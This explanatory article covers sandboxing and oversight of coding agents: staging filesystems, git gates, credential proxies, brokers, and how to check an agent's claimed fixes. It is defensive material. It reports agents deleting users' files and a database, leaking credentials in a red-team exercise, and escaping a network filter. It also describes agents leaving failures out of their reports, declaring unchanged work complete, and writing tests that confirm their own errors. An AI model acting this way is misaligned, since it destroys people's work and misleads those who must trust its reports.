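The explanation is technically plausible, since a check for symbolic links can easily miss junctions. The exact figures are harder to trust, because the news reports all repeat the same post and none includes an independent examination of the computer.

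None of the reports describes the mirror as a Git worktree, so this isn't a failure of Git's worktree commands. The same thing could still happen in a worktree, because developers sometimes link large folders into a new worktree to avoid copying them, and a deletion that follows such a link can remove files outside the disposable copy. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code removes a worktree on Windows, it deletes a junction without deleting the files behind it. That protection is part of Claude Code's own removal procedure and wouldn't cover a deletion script that the agent writes.

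Many replies on Reddit correctly told the developer that they should have pushed their work to a remote repository. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a local Git repository is not an independent backup, because one operation can destroy both the files and their history. A second worktree would not have been a backup either, because it would have depended on the same `.git` directory.

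### Is a worktree worth the trouble if someone is watching?

It can be reasonable to work without a worktree. A developer who commits their work first, gives the agent a small task and reads each edit can undo a bad change to a tracked file with `git restore`. They don't have to reinstall packages, copy ignored files or remember to delete old directories, and they can see the change immediately in the program they already have running. Anthropic presents worktrees mainly as a way to run several sessions in parallel, not as a precaution that every session needs.

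The usual reply is correct that people don't watch as closely as they intend to, and that a command can do its damage before anyone reads the result. But this only partly supports using worktrees. Someone watching the stock-options agent would have had less than two minutes to react, but a worktree with the same junctions wouldn't have saved the files.

A better reason to use worktrees is that they keep the agent's edits apart from the developer's. If both change `invoice.py` in the same directory, Git can show how the file differs from B but not who changed which line. To reject the agent's work, the developer then has to pick it out by hand, and an agent that tries to clean up may discard the developer's edits, as Codex did in the earlier case. With a separate worktree, the developer can test the agent's changes alone and reject them all by deleting the worktree.

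For a small task with one closely watched agent, committing and pushing first is probably enough. Pushing also protects against the loss of `.git`, which a worktree does not. A worktree is worth the extra setup when the developer wants to keep editing while the agent works, or runs several agents at once, but the developer should still push first.

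## Can the filesystem itself hold every change until the user accepts it?

A filesystem is the part of an operating system that turns a path such as `billing/invoice.py` into stored bytes. Every program, even a script started by another script, goes through it to read, write, rename or delete a file. The filesystem is therefore a better place to catch changes than the harness, which can inspect only a command's text.

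Zhong and colleagues built the YoloFS filesystem to hold an agent's changes back until the user commits them to the real files. It sits between the agent's commands and the whole disk.

### Why Git and existing filesystems fall short

Git covers only the files it tracks, so it misses ignored files and everything outside the repository. The agent can also damage Git's history in `.git`. Git could be extended to cover every file the agent can reach, but it finds changes by scanning directories and records them by hashing files and storing copies. On a whole disk, that would be slow and take up a lot of space.

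Versioning filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs keep earlier states of the disk, but they don't separate one writer's changes from another's. Rolling a directory back to remove the agent's work also removes whatever the developer saved there in the meantime. These filesystems also use their own disk formats, so a developer using another format would have to move their data first.

Union filesystems come closer to holding every change until the user accepts it. Linux's OverlayFS presents two directory trees as one. The lower tree keeps the original files unchanged, and all changes go to the upper tree. Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem* that when a program opens a lower file for writing, OverlayFS first copies the whole file to the upper tree, even if the program then changes nothing. When a program deletes a lower file, OverlayFS hides the original by putting a marker called a whiteout in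 the upper tree. The user can then discard the agent's work by deleting the upper tree. Some projects already stage agents' changes this way.

Renames in this design can require copying a lot of data. To rename a 2 GB file from the lower tree, OverlayFS copies all 2 GB, although the contents stay the same. By default it can't rename a lower directory, so the `mv` command copies everything in it instead. An optional setting avoids this copying for directories but not for files.

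Undoing a single command is also hard, because the upper tree holds only the combined result of all changes so far. To preserve the state before each command, a program has to freeze the upper tree and stack a new one on top. Looking up a file can then mean searching the whole stack. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots, but an agent can run hundreds of commands in a session.

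### How YoloFS holds a change back

YoloFS avoids these problems by storing a file's contents separately from its path. It puts the contents of every file that the agent creates or changes into one flat directory, the file store, under a number instead of a name. An override tree, held in memory, maps each affected path to a numbered file in the store, to a file on the real disk, or to nothing. A path with no entry leads to the real file. Each time the tree changes, YoloFS appends a record to a session journal.

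Suppose the billing directory contains `invoice.py`, `notes.md` and a 2 GB file called `archive.csv`, and the agent does three things.

1. It edits `invoice.py`. YoloFS copies the file into the store as file 1, points the path at the copy and records the change in the journal. Further writes go straight to file 1 and need no new record.
2. It deletes `notes.md`. YoloFS maps the path to nothing and records a deletion.
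3. It renames `archive.csv` to `invoices-2025.csv`. YoloFS points the new name at the real `archive.csv`, maps the old name to nothing and records a rename. It copies none of the 2 GB.

| Path | Real disk | Override tree | Agent's view | Net change shown to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoice.py` | Old version | File 1 in the store | New version | Modified |
| `notes.md` | Present | Nothing | Absent | Deleted |
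| `archive.csv` | Present | Nothing | Absent | Renamed to `invoices-2025.csv` |
| `invoices-2025.csv` | Absent | The real `archive.csv` | Present | (the same rename) |

A command-line program prepares the last column by replaying the journal, rebuilding the override tree and comparing it with the real disk. It shows the net result, so a temporary file that the agent created and then deleted doesn't appear.

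If the user commits, the program puts file 1 in place of the old `invoice.py`, deletes the real `notes.md` and renames the real archive. If the user aborts, YoloFS clears the store, the journal and the override tree, and leaves the real files unchanged. The user can also leave the changes staged and decide later. The store and journal are on disk, so staged work survives a crash.

The agent can neither commit nor abort. Its commands run with YoloFS as their root directory, so every path they can name goes through YoloFS. When a process tries to commit, the kernel checks its root directory and rejects the commit if that root is YoloFS.

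Unlike a worktree, this arrangement gives the agent the developer's current files, including the half-finished discounts, the ignored `.env` and the installed packages. It also protects against far more of the damage described earlier. On a Linux machine, YoloFS would have staged the dropped stash and the deletions of the `.git` and home directories, and the user could have aborted them all.

YoloFS is weaker than Git when two people, or a person and an agent, change the same file. Git merges the two versions or reports a conflict. Zhong and colleagues describe a commit step that simply installs the staged file at its path. If the developer corrected a tax rate in `invoice.py` while the agent was fixing the rounding, committing would presumably restore the old tax rate. A careful reviewer could spot this, because the correction would look like something the agent had removed. The paper leaves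 conflicts between sessions to other systems.

Aborting also destroys the record of the session. Anyone who may later need to explain why they rejected a change should save the review and the journal first.

### Going back one command

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files that command changed. Each snapshot is only a marker in the journal, so taking one copies no files. If a later command opens an already staged file for writing, YoloFS puts the new version in a new numbered file and keeps the old one.

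Suppose one command fixes the rounding and the next runs a formatter that unexpectedly deletes the documentation. The agent can return to the snapshot between the two commands. Zhong and colleagues call this travelling. The command-line program replays the journal records that led to that state, rebuilds the override tree and passes it to the kernel. This restores the documentation and keeps the rounding fix.

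The journal still contains the formatter's changes, followed by a record of the return. The user can see what went wrong, and the agent can reapply the changes if returning was a mistake. A ZFS rollback would discard everything after the chosen snapshot, including the evidence.

### Permission when a program touches a path

Staging can't undo a read, so YoloFS also attaches access rules to paths. A rule can allow everything, allow reading but ask before writing, allow only reading, deny all access, or ask every time. It covers everything below its path unless a more specific rule applies.

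When a command tries to access a path that needs the user's decision, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the name of the program. The user can allow or deny that one access, or save the answer as a lasting rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the access. The agent can't answer the request or change the rules.

In Zhong and colleagues' example, an agent builds a project that depends on a malicious package, and the package's build script tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines. An ordinary harness would prompt the user to approve `cargo build`, which looks harmless. YoloFS instead prompts the user to approve a program reading `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, which most developers would know to refuse.

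Existing sandboxes are less flexible because someone has to predict what the agent will need. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, fixes the set of visible files at launch. Landlock, a Linux feature that Codex and Cursor use, lets a running process add restrictions but not remove them. A legitimate command that needs another file then fails, and the user has to restart it with broader access.

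Path rules still offer only limited protection for secrets that the work requires. If the billing tests need the database password in `.env`, the user has to let them read it, and YoloFS doesn't control what a program does with the password afterwards.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents would use the undo, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects of 10 to 41 lines. In each, they asked the agent to do a routine task, such as running a code checker or cleaning up build files, without telling it to look for damage. The command for the task also damaged the project. The cause was a short script that the agent could have read first, a chain of scripts or, in three cases, a compiled program with no source code.

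They ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and three other agents without it.

| | Undid the damage | Accepted it, but only in staging | Asked the user | Damaged the real files | Did not run the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

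In the formatter task, Claude Code saw from the list of changed files that the command had rewritten two source files and deleted two documents. It went back to the earlier snapshot and only then read the script, which it called "destructive". Before it saw the list, it had only the command's name, which gave it no reason to investigate.

The agent got three tasks wrong. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another directory and then deleted the original. The agent noticed this but took it for normal deployment. In another, an installer overwrote `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults, which the agent judged "safe and expected for a dependency installation". In the third, a program meant to repair configuration files reset them instead, and the agent read the results and mistook them for the fixes it wanted.

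The agent missed the damage in cases where it resembled the job. How well the damage was hidden doesn't explain these failures, because the agent missed what a short, readable deployment script did but undid the damage from two of the three compiled programs. This is a bad sign for the rounding error, since a wrong change to `invoice.py` will look like the kind of change the developer asked for.

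YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results*, a page on the project's website, summarises this experiment as 11 out of 11 for YoloFS and 0 out of 11 for every other setup. That is too generous to YoloFS, because in three of the 11 tasks someone still had to notice the damage in the review. Codex also left the decision to the user in all 11 tasks, but the page scores it 0. There is a fair reason to treat the two differently, since Codex's request showed only the command, while YoloFS's review lists the deleted files. But testing whether people would reject those changes requires human reviewers, and this experiment had none.

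The comparison also changes two things at once, because YoloFS both shows the agent what changed and lets it undo those changes. A list of changed files alone might have produced some of the benefit, although without staging the agent would have had no dependable way to restore them. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may read more scripts before running them. The eleven handmade tasks show that agents can correct themselves this way, but not how often they would in real projects.

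### Fewer interruptions, mostly inside the project

A second test measured how often each system interrupts the user. Each of its 112 tasks involved a single file operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project. An automated driver approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could.

| | Tasks completed | Requests per task | Inside the project | Outside the project |
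|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The overall figures also include tasks that reached files through symbolic links. Most of the reduction in permission prompts compared with plain Claude Code comes from work inside the project, where YoloFS needs no permission because the user can still reject every change. YoloFS asks almost as often as Claude Code for work outside the project. Codex does equally well on this measure by running commands in a sandbox that can write to the project and asking only when a command has to leave the sandbox. But the sandbox doesn't hold changes to the project's files until the user accepts them.

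The count covers only requests that stop the agent, so it leaves out the review at the end, which may be more work. In a separate speed test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files, many presumably produced by the checkout and the build. That list is too long to read, so a user would have to filter it or trust that the parts they skip are harmless.

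In that test, YoloFS was as fast as ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, except that the commit took an extra 3.5 seconds. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. BranchFS, a research filesystem for agents, added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug. Reading and writing a 1 GB file took about as long on YoloFS as on ext4, but the file was already in the store, so the result excludes the time YoloFS takes to copy a real file when a program first opens it for writing.

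For now, the main practical obstacle is that YoloFS is a research system that runs inside the Linux kernel and supports only the kernel versions in Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. Developers on Windows or macOS can't use it directly.

### What staging cannot undo

YoloFS can only hold back file changes made through it. Aborting a session can't undo the leak of a key or recall a sent email, and it would not have saved the PocketOS database, which the agent deleted through a remote service. YoloFS might have prompted the user before the agent opened the file containing the token, but only if the rules for that path required it.

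The same limit can apply on the developer's own computer. If the developer started the test database outside YoloFS, the database program writes directly to the real disk. An agent that uses it to delete a table changes real data, and the change won't appear in the review.

Zhong and colleagues treat such effects as a separate problem. They suggest that databases and online services could follow the same principles by showing an agent's effects, making them reversible where possible and requiring permission where not. Until those services do, aborting a session can leave some of its effects in place. Suppose the agent commits its rounding fix to a branch and pushes it to GitHub, and the user then aborts. The commits disappear from the user's computer but remain on GitHub. To prevent the push, someone would have had to deny the agent the GitHub credential or network access.

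## How can an agent work without access to the real repository or its credentials?

An agent can't push to GitHub if it has no credential that GitHub accepts and no way to make another program push for it. Several systems therefore divide the work between two processes. One runs the agent and edits the files, while the other holds the credential and publishes a change only after a person or a fixed check accepts it.

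Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe *L3M*, a system built at Amazon for running agents, and state the general rule that whoever can produce an effect must not also be able to authorise it. The credential confinement that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose applies this rule to the merge token.

The token has to be hidden from the agent, but hiding it doesn't stop the agent from using it. If a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) adds the GitHub token to every request the agent sends, the agent never sees the token and so can't leak it. But the agent can still push to main, because the proxy adds the token to that push too. To prevent this, either the proxy has to check what each request would do, or the agent's pushes have to go somewhere harmless.

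### Terok puts a stand-in where GitHub would be

Terok, an open-source system from a German research centre, takes the second approach. Its designers want agents to work for long stretches without asking permission, so *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* treats the model, any instructions it picks up and all the code it writes as untrusted.

Each task runs in its own container, where the agent can install packages, delete directories and run any command without touching the developer's home directory. An experimental option uses a small virtual machine instead, for stronger isolation.

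The real keys stay in an encrypted vault outside the container. The container gets short-lived substitutes, which Terok calls phantom tokens. When the agent contacts its model provider, a proxy outside the container swaps in the real key. A malicious package that copies every secret in the container gets only the substitutes.

A firewall blocks outgoing connections except to addresses on the task's list. If a program tries a new address, the developer gets a desktop notification and can allow or refuse it.

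The last part is the Git gate, a repository on the developer's machine that Terok fills from the real one. Terok sets the gate as the container's `origin`, the repository Git fetches from and pushes to by default. The agent can see only the branches in the gate. The paper describes a separate gate for each task, but Terok's *Git Gate and Security Modes* shows one per project, with a separate working copy for each task. If tasks share a gate, one agent can presumably see branches that another has pushed.

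### The invoice fix, from push to release

The developer asks for the rounding fix, and Terok starts a container with a copy of the billing code at B. The agent edits `invoice.py`, makes a few commits on `agent/rounding` and runs `git push`. The push succeeds, but the commits have reached only the gate, not GitHub, so no deployment can start.

The developer then releases the change from outside the container. With plain Git, the commands could look like this, where `B` and `C` are commit IDs.

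```
git fetch /path/to/gate/billing.git agent/rounding
git rev-parse FETCH_HEAD
git diff B C
git push origin C:refs/heads/rounding-fix
```

The second command prints C, the ID of the commit the developer just fetched. The developer reads the difference between B and C, then uses their own credential to push C to a new branch on GitHub. Colleagues can review it there before anyone merges it into main.

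The last command names C by its ID because the agent can keep pushing to the gate while the developer is reading. Any newer commits stay in the gate until the developer has looked at them too.

Fetching copies commits but not hooks or settings, so the gate avoids the risk of a worktree's shared hooks. But if the developer runs the fetched code, a test that the agent rewrote would still run with the developer's permissions, on a machine that holds their keys, so it's safer to run the tests in another container.

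The gate determines only where an ordinary push goes. According to Terok's documentation, it doesn't stop the agent from trying to contact GitHub directly, so it needs the firewall as well. Some settings also weaken the gate. In "online" mode, the agent pushes straight to the real repository, and the gate only speeds up the initial copy.

A project can also let the agent use an SSH key, for example to fetch private submodules. The key stays in the vault, which signs with it on the agent's behalf. If the key has write access to the real repository, the agent can write to that repository through the vault. According to the documentation, users should make sure the key doesn't have that access.

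The Terok paper bases its case for this approach on the design, and reports no tests of how well the approach works or how much it slows developers down.

### How much does a network filter decide?

Some filters check only the address of a request. If the developer allows GitHub's address so that the agent can download a library, such a filter also lets through attempts to upload. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* describes a proxy that inspects the requests themselves. Its example policy lets the agent read through GitHub's API but rejects requests to create, change or delete anything there.

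Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its filter allowed their address. An outside report showed that an attacker could get a user's files out through that address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, concludes from this failure that allowing an address grants every function available there. Anthropic's new proxy inspects traffic to the company's servers and passes only requests that carry the session's own token.

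Any of these systems has to keep one connection open so the agent can reach its model. Whatever the agent reads can end up in the text the harness sends to the model provider. A company that can't accept this has to run a model on its own machines, which Terok supports.

### A gatekeeper on the server

With Terok, main is safe only as long as nobody forwards a bad commit. The proof-writing system *TLA-Verus* puts the check on the repository, so no commit can reach main without passing it.

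The system uses three accounts on a Linux machine. One runs the prover, the agent that writes the proofs, and another runs the reviewer. The third belongs to the gatekeeper, a set of ordinary scripts that owns the official repository. The prover's account can't read that repository's files. Instead, the prover works in its own clone, and a small helper program passes its fetches and pushes to the gatekeeper. The machine's configuration limits the prover to eight fixed requests, such as running the checks, asking for a review or asking for a merge.

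When a push arrives, the gatekeeper's Git service runs a hook that only the machine's administrator can edit. The hook accepts new commits on the dev branch, blocks deletion of dev or main, and rejects pushes to any other branch or tag. It moves main only by fast-forward, to a commit that has passed the mechanical checks and has an accepted review. The commit must also never have been rejected, so the prover can't keep requesting reviews of the same commit until one is favourable. The gatekeeper keeps these verdicts in a signed log.

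The reviewer is a language model that starts with a fresh context, reads what the prover has added and returns a verdict with a list of problems. Using a model instead of a person is reasonable for proofs, because the program Verus checks the logic mechanically and further checks confirm that the prover hasn't altered the problem or assumed the answer. The reviewer mainly flags untidy proofs and challenges the prover's claims that a statement is false.

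In one run, the prover proved a theorem about a defective specification. It first claimed that a protocol for choosing a leader among several computers could choose two at once. The reviewer found a mistake in the argument, and the prover then proved that the protocol can't choose two leaders. The reason is that the protocol, as written, never chooses a leader when there are two or more computers. The run exposed this defect, but someone who needs a working protocol would still want to repair the specification before relying on the theorem.

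The billing repository has no program that can check a rounding rule against the company's contracts, so the company could copy the separate accounts and the hook but have the hook require a person's approval instead of a model's. As with Terok, it would be relying on the design, because the thousands of proofs TLA-Verus has completed show that its agents are good at proving things but don't show that its boundary would stop an agent that tried to cross it.

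Companies that keep their code on GitHub can't install their own hook there, but a proxy can do some of the same checks. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code's cloud sessions. Git inside the session sends the proxy a limited credential, and the proxy checks the request before attaching the real GitHub token.

The proxy's checks seem to have changed. According to Anthropic's documentation in early June 2026, the proxy allowed pushes only to the session's current working branch. By late June, according to Anthropic, it rejected branch deletions and tag pushes, while GitHub's own rules decided which branches a session could update. If the access that the user connected can bypass a rule, so can the session's push. An administrator of the billing repository should therefore protect main with a rule that even their own account can't bypass, or connect an account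 with fewer rights.

### A broker that checks the object, not the name

A gate doesn't restrict what the agent does inside its own copy, so the agent can still read a password that the tests need. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) goes further by putting a check between the agent and every file, program and network address.

Commey argues that existing checks often approve a name, even though the effect depends on the object the name leads to. The junctions that led to the deleted stock-options files are an example of this happening by accident.

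In Commey's macOS prototype, ZTAC, the agent's own process can't open the project's files, connect to the network or start programs. It can only send signed requests to a broker, a separate process that acts for it. If the agent asks to change `invoice.py`, the broker first verifies who sent the request, then handles it in four steps.

1. **Resolve.** The broker follows the path, including any links, to the actual file and confirms that it's inside the project. For a command, it works out the exact program, arguments and directory.
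2. **Decide.** It applies its rules to that file and not to the wording of the request. The agent can freely change most project files. It needs approval to read likely password files or to write files that other tools will later run, and it can't write directly to `.git`.
3. **Carry out.** The broker reaches the file without following any links. For a read, it also confirms that it has opened the same file it made the decision about. If the request is to run a program, the broker starts it in a sandbox built from the same rules.
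4. **Record.** It logs the decision before acting and the result afterwards.

When a request needs approval, the broker shows a person the file or program it has found, regardless of the name the agent used. The approval covers only that agent's request for that file or program. It works once and expires after ten minutes. For a Git commit, it also covers the staged files, so if the agent stages anything else, the approval no longer applies.

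Commey doesn't claim the same protection for merges, because the approval leaves out some of the branches and files that a merge depends on. That is a serious gap for the billing repository, where the merge is the step that matters. ZTAC also gives Git no network access, so someone else has to push an approved commit to GitHub.

### What the broker stopped, and what it cost

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against the broker and against simpler arrangements, along with 46 ordinary operations and seven complete workflows on a small Python project. The sandbox baseline restricts only the commands that the agent runs, as many current products do.

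| | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Attacks held for review | Operations completed (of 46) | Workflows completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowed tools and a command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Broker, with the agent's own process unconfined | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

Both attacks that beat the full system took data that the rules let the agent read and sent it to an address that the rules let it contact. The agent's own process needs a sandbox too, because the ten additional successful attacks in the row above the full system's all went around the broker.

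The comparison is slightly unfair to the simpler arrangements because 11 of the attacks target signed requests and approvals, which those arrangements don't have, so they automatically fail against all 11. Without those attacks, the command sandbox still fails against 45 of the remaining 63, while ZTAC fails against 2.

The broker held 14 attacks for review, and nobody answered those requests during the test. If a careless person had approved them all, as many as 16 attacks could have succeeded instead of 2. Removing the approval step let 18 more attacks through, more than removing any other single defence. ZTAC also required approval eight times in the 46 ordinary operations, but Commey didn't study how well people judge such requests.

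No one should expect a failure rate of two in 74 in practice. Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks, and found and fixed eight flaws in the system during the work, so the final score comes partly from problems the author already knew about. The requests also came from scripts, not a working agent.

A request that does no work takes 4 milliseconds, and starting a program takes 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC than without it. These delays are hardly noticeable next to the time a model takes to reply. But the broker handles one request at a time, so a slow test run holds up every other agent that shares the broker.

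The work that ZTAC prevents is a much bigger drawback. ZTAC doesn't let a program start another program, which rules out many build tools. The three failed workflows involved a build of that kind, a Python virtual environment (a separate set of packages for one project) and `git commit -a`, which commits changed files without staging them first. ZTAC refuses the last because it would include any changes made after the review.

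The broker also won't run programs if any file in the project has a second name on the disk, called a hard link, because the rules might protect only one of the names. Git creates hard links when it clones a repository from a local directory, so a disposable copy made this way needs the `--no-hardlinks` option.

### What Anthropic does in its own products

Anthropic's May 2026 post describes different arrangements for three products, including the chat service claude.ai and Cowork. In claude.ai, the model runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. The container lasts for one session and has no access to the user's computer. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only its settings folder and the folders the user has chosen. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a session token that can be cancelled separately.

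Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer. By default, its sandbox lets commands read files but blocks network access and writes outside the project. Commands may therefore be able to read a key stored on the disk, but the network block stops them from sending it elsewhere. Of the three products, Claude Code is the closest to the billing example and confines credentials the least.

Anthropic built sandboxes because asking users for permission worked badly. Users approved about 93% of requests, and paid less attention as the requests piled up. The sandbox reduced requests by 84%. Most of what an agent asks to do is harmless, so the 93% doesn't measure how often people would approve harmful requests. But it's still a reason to doubt that a tired developer would have refused all 14 requests that Commey's broker held back.

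Agents still need these limits even as models improve. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the leak, because the instructions came from the user and didn't look suspicious.

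Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was useless whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export its event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

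The standard parts held, while Anthropic's own additions failed. Virtual machines and the kernel's filters have survived years of attacks, but the proxy that let files out of Cowork was new. This counts in favour of TLA-Verus, which relies largely on ordinary Linux accounts, and of Terok's gate, which is a plain Git repository. It counts against ZTAC, which adds 3,164 lines of new code that have to be right, and against Terok's vault and firewall controls, which are also new.

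### Which arrangement suits which work?

Another option, from Eisenach and colleagues, is to limit the agent's publishing instead of forbidding it. An L3M agent can push without asking, but only from its own branches and only to remote repositories that a person named in advance. The agent can also edit a Makefile, the file that lists a project's build commands, but a person has to approve its exact contents before L3M will run it, and any edit cancels the approval.

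The researchers have mathematical proofs for several individual checks but claim none for a whole session. They also warn that an agent can push any secret it can read.

| | What the user has to trust | Who lets a change out | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terok | The host computer, the container software, the gate, firewall and vault | The developer | Connections to addresses nobody has allowed |
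| TLA-Verus | The Linux machine, the gatekeeper, the proof checker and the model reviewer | The gatekeeper | Unreviewed merges, and any branch except dev and main |
| ZTAC | macOS, the broker, its rules and the person who answers requests | A person, for each commit | Programs that start other programs, virtual environments, Git over the network |
| L3M | The Lean language tools, Linux, Git, the model provider and the person who sets the limits | The agent, within those limits | Pushes to other remotes, and unreviewed shell commands |
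| Claude Code in the cloud | Anthropic's machines and proxy, and GitHub's branch rules | The agent, on any branch the rules allow | Pushes of tags and branch deletions |

For the billing repository, a gate like Terok's is probably the best choice. It lets the agent run ordinary builds and tests and leaves the release to someone who can read the change. The developer should still keep production passwords out of the container. ZTAC makes more sense when the project itself contains material the agent mustn't read without permission and the tests can run without starting other programs.

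## What shows that an agent's change works?

Before releasing the rounding fix, the developer needs evidence that it works. The weakest evidence is the agent's own report that it fixed the error and the tests pass. A log is better because the harness, not the agent, records each command the agent ran and its output. The best evidence comes from a separate process that applies the change to a clean copy of the code and runs the tests again.

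*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence more simply, into soft and hard. Soft evidence depends on trusting text the model wrote, while a program can check hard evidence without relying on the model. The log and the rerun are both hard evidence, but they deserve separate grades because an accurate log can record tests that show very little.

### What the agent reports

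A report can mislead by leaving something out. In one case from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), an agent changing the testing tool pytest tried to run the tests without its changes for comparison. It backed up its modified files and reverted them, but the shell stopped with an error before any test ran. The agent restored its work from the backups and completed the comparison on a second attempt. Its reports give the final results but omit the failed attempt, during which the agent's work existed only in temporary files.

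Jarmak recounts a worse case, in which an agent resumed a task after an earlier attempt had changed nothing. The agent found a nearly finished task list, an account of earlier progress and a clean worktree (one with no uncommitted changes). It ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, again without changing anything.

The list, the progress message and the clean worktree all came from the same failed attempt, although they seemed to confirm one another. The worktree would have looked just as clean if the agent had finished the work and committed it. This is one practitioner's anecdote, so it can't show how often such failures happen, but they could happen without an unusual fault.

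Comparing the worktree with the starting commit would have exposed the mistake. If the rounding worktree is clean and its latest commit is still B, the agent has changed none of the tracked files. Jarmak recommends that a resumed agent make this comparison first, then look for the files the task should have produced and rerun the relevant tests before trusting any task list.

Jarmak's system once gave several agents the wrong starting commit. It now checks the repository instead of asking the agent. If a worktree is on the wrong branch and contains nothing worth saving, the system rebuilds it. If it contains work that the system can't safely move, the system stops with an error.

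### What to keep from a failed run

When an attempt fails, Jarmak advises keeping its worktree, including uncommitted changes, along with the same records worth saving from any other run. Each attempt should have its own identity, so that the next one doesn't treat a partly completed checklist as its own work. If an attempt changed nothing, its record should show that. Retrying without checking what the previous attempt did can also repeat a step that had already succeeded, such as opening a pull request.

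The log should cover the whole run, because the visible error often comes long after its cause. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, finds that the decisive mistake typically comes early, at a median of step 7, and becomes observable about ten steps later. In one run, the agent's command to enter a repository silently failed at step 2. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong directory and got its first error only when it tried to stage the files in Git. The end of that log alone would not show what caused the error.

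An agent may also need more than a patch to resume work. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a Git diff leaves out installed packages, the state of running services and files that programs generated. A snapshot of the whole machine preserves them, so another agent can continue from a promising point. The snapshot may contain passwords and unsafe code, so it belongs in private storage. Starting from scratch is simpler if the failed state wouldn't help diagnose the problem and repeating every step is harmless.

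### How a true log can mislead

Suppose the harness's log shows that the agent ran `pytest` on the rounding fix and that it exited with code 0, which means success. The developer then knows that some tests ran and passed, but not whether those tests would have caught a bad fix.

The agent may have written or changed the tests that its change passes. *RepoClean* (2026) evaluates whether agents can remove obsolete code without breaking anything. In one task, the model Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed and wrote a test to check that it was gone. That test passed, but a test file that had passed before the change now failed. Kimi's test may not have been an attempt to cheat, but it was based on the same mistake as its code. All seven models in the study broke some test files that had previously passed.

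The environment can mislead in the same way. The agent might install a newer version of the library that handles decimal numbers without updating the project's list of dependencies. The tests would pass in the agent's container, but the live service would still use the old version and round differently.

Leftover files are harder to notice. Suppose the billing program reads a table of tax rates that a script generates and Git ignores. The agent generates the table early and later breaks the script. The tests still pass because the old table is there, but anyone who starts from a fresh copy gets no table.

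### Running the checks on a clean copy

A fresh copy would reveal both the missing library and the broken script. *SWE-Prometheus* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one in its benchmark, which asks agents to improve a repository's tests, documentation, dependencies and so on without telling them what is wrong. For the rounding fix, the procedure would look like this.

1. Rebuild the code at B.
2. Run the checks on it, to make sure that they work before the agent changes anything.
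3. Start the agent with its instructions.
4. When it stops, archive its output and its patch.
5. Apply the patch to a fresh copy of B that the agent has never touched.
6. Run the checks there.
7. Assess the results and store them.

The benchmark discards the agent's container after the agent submits its patch. Wu and colleagues never run the final checks in the agent's working tree, because unrecorded caches or generated files could affect the result. A developer may still keep a failed run's container to diagnose the failure, as long as the checks run elsewhere.

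With the patch saved earlier as `rounding.patch`, the developer can prepare the copy from the directory that contains `billing`.

```
git clone --no-hardlinks billing billing-check
cd billing-check
git checkout --detach B
git apply --exclude='tests/*' ../rounding.patch
```

The `--exclude` option leaves out everything the agent changed in the `tests` directory, so the copy contains the new `invoice.py` and the old tests. For the missing cent, the developer then adds a test that the agent has never been able to edit. Both sets of tests should run before and after the patch.

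| | On B | On B with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Existing invoice tests | Pass | Pass |
| The developer's test for the missing cent | Fail | Pass |

The failure on B shows that the test can detect the error. If the new test already passes on B, it isn't testing what customers complained about.

The agent's own tests may still be worth keeping, but someone should read them first, along with any changes to settings that determine which tests run. Sometimes an old test is wrong, and then a person has to decide what the new expected result should be.

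The checks need to run in their own container, without passwords or access to live systems. The container should install its packages from the project's list instead of copying them from the agent's environment. The program that starts the tests and stores the result should run outside the container, where the agent's code can't alter it.

In the benchmark, each check's record includes the exact command, the directory, the tool versions, the start and end times, the exit code, whether the command timed out and a digest of its output. For the rounding fix, the developer should also record B's ID and digests of the patch and the tests, because without them nobody could later tell which change had passed which tests.

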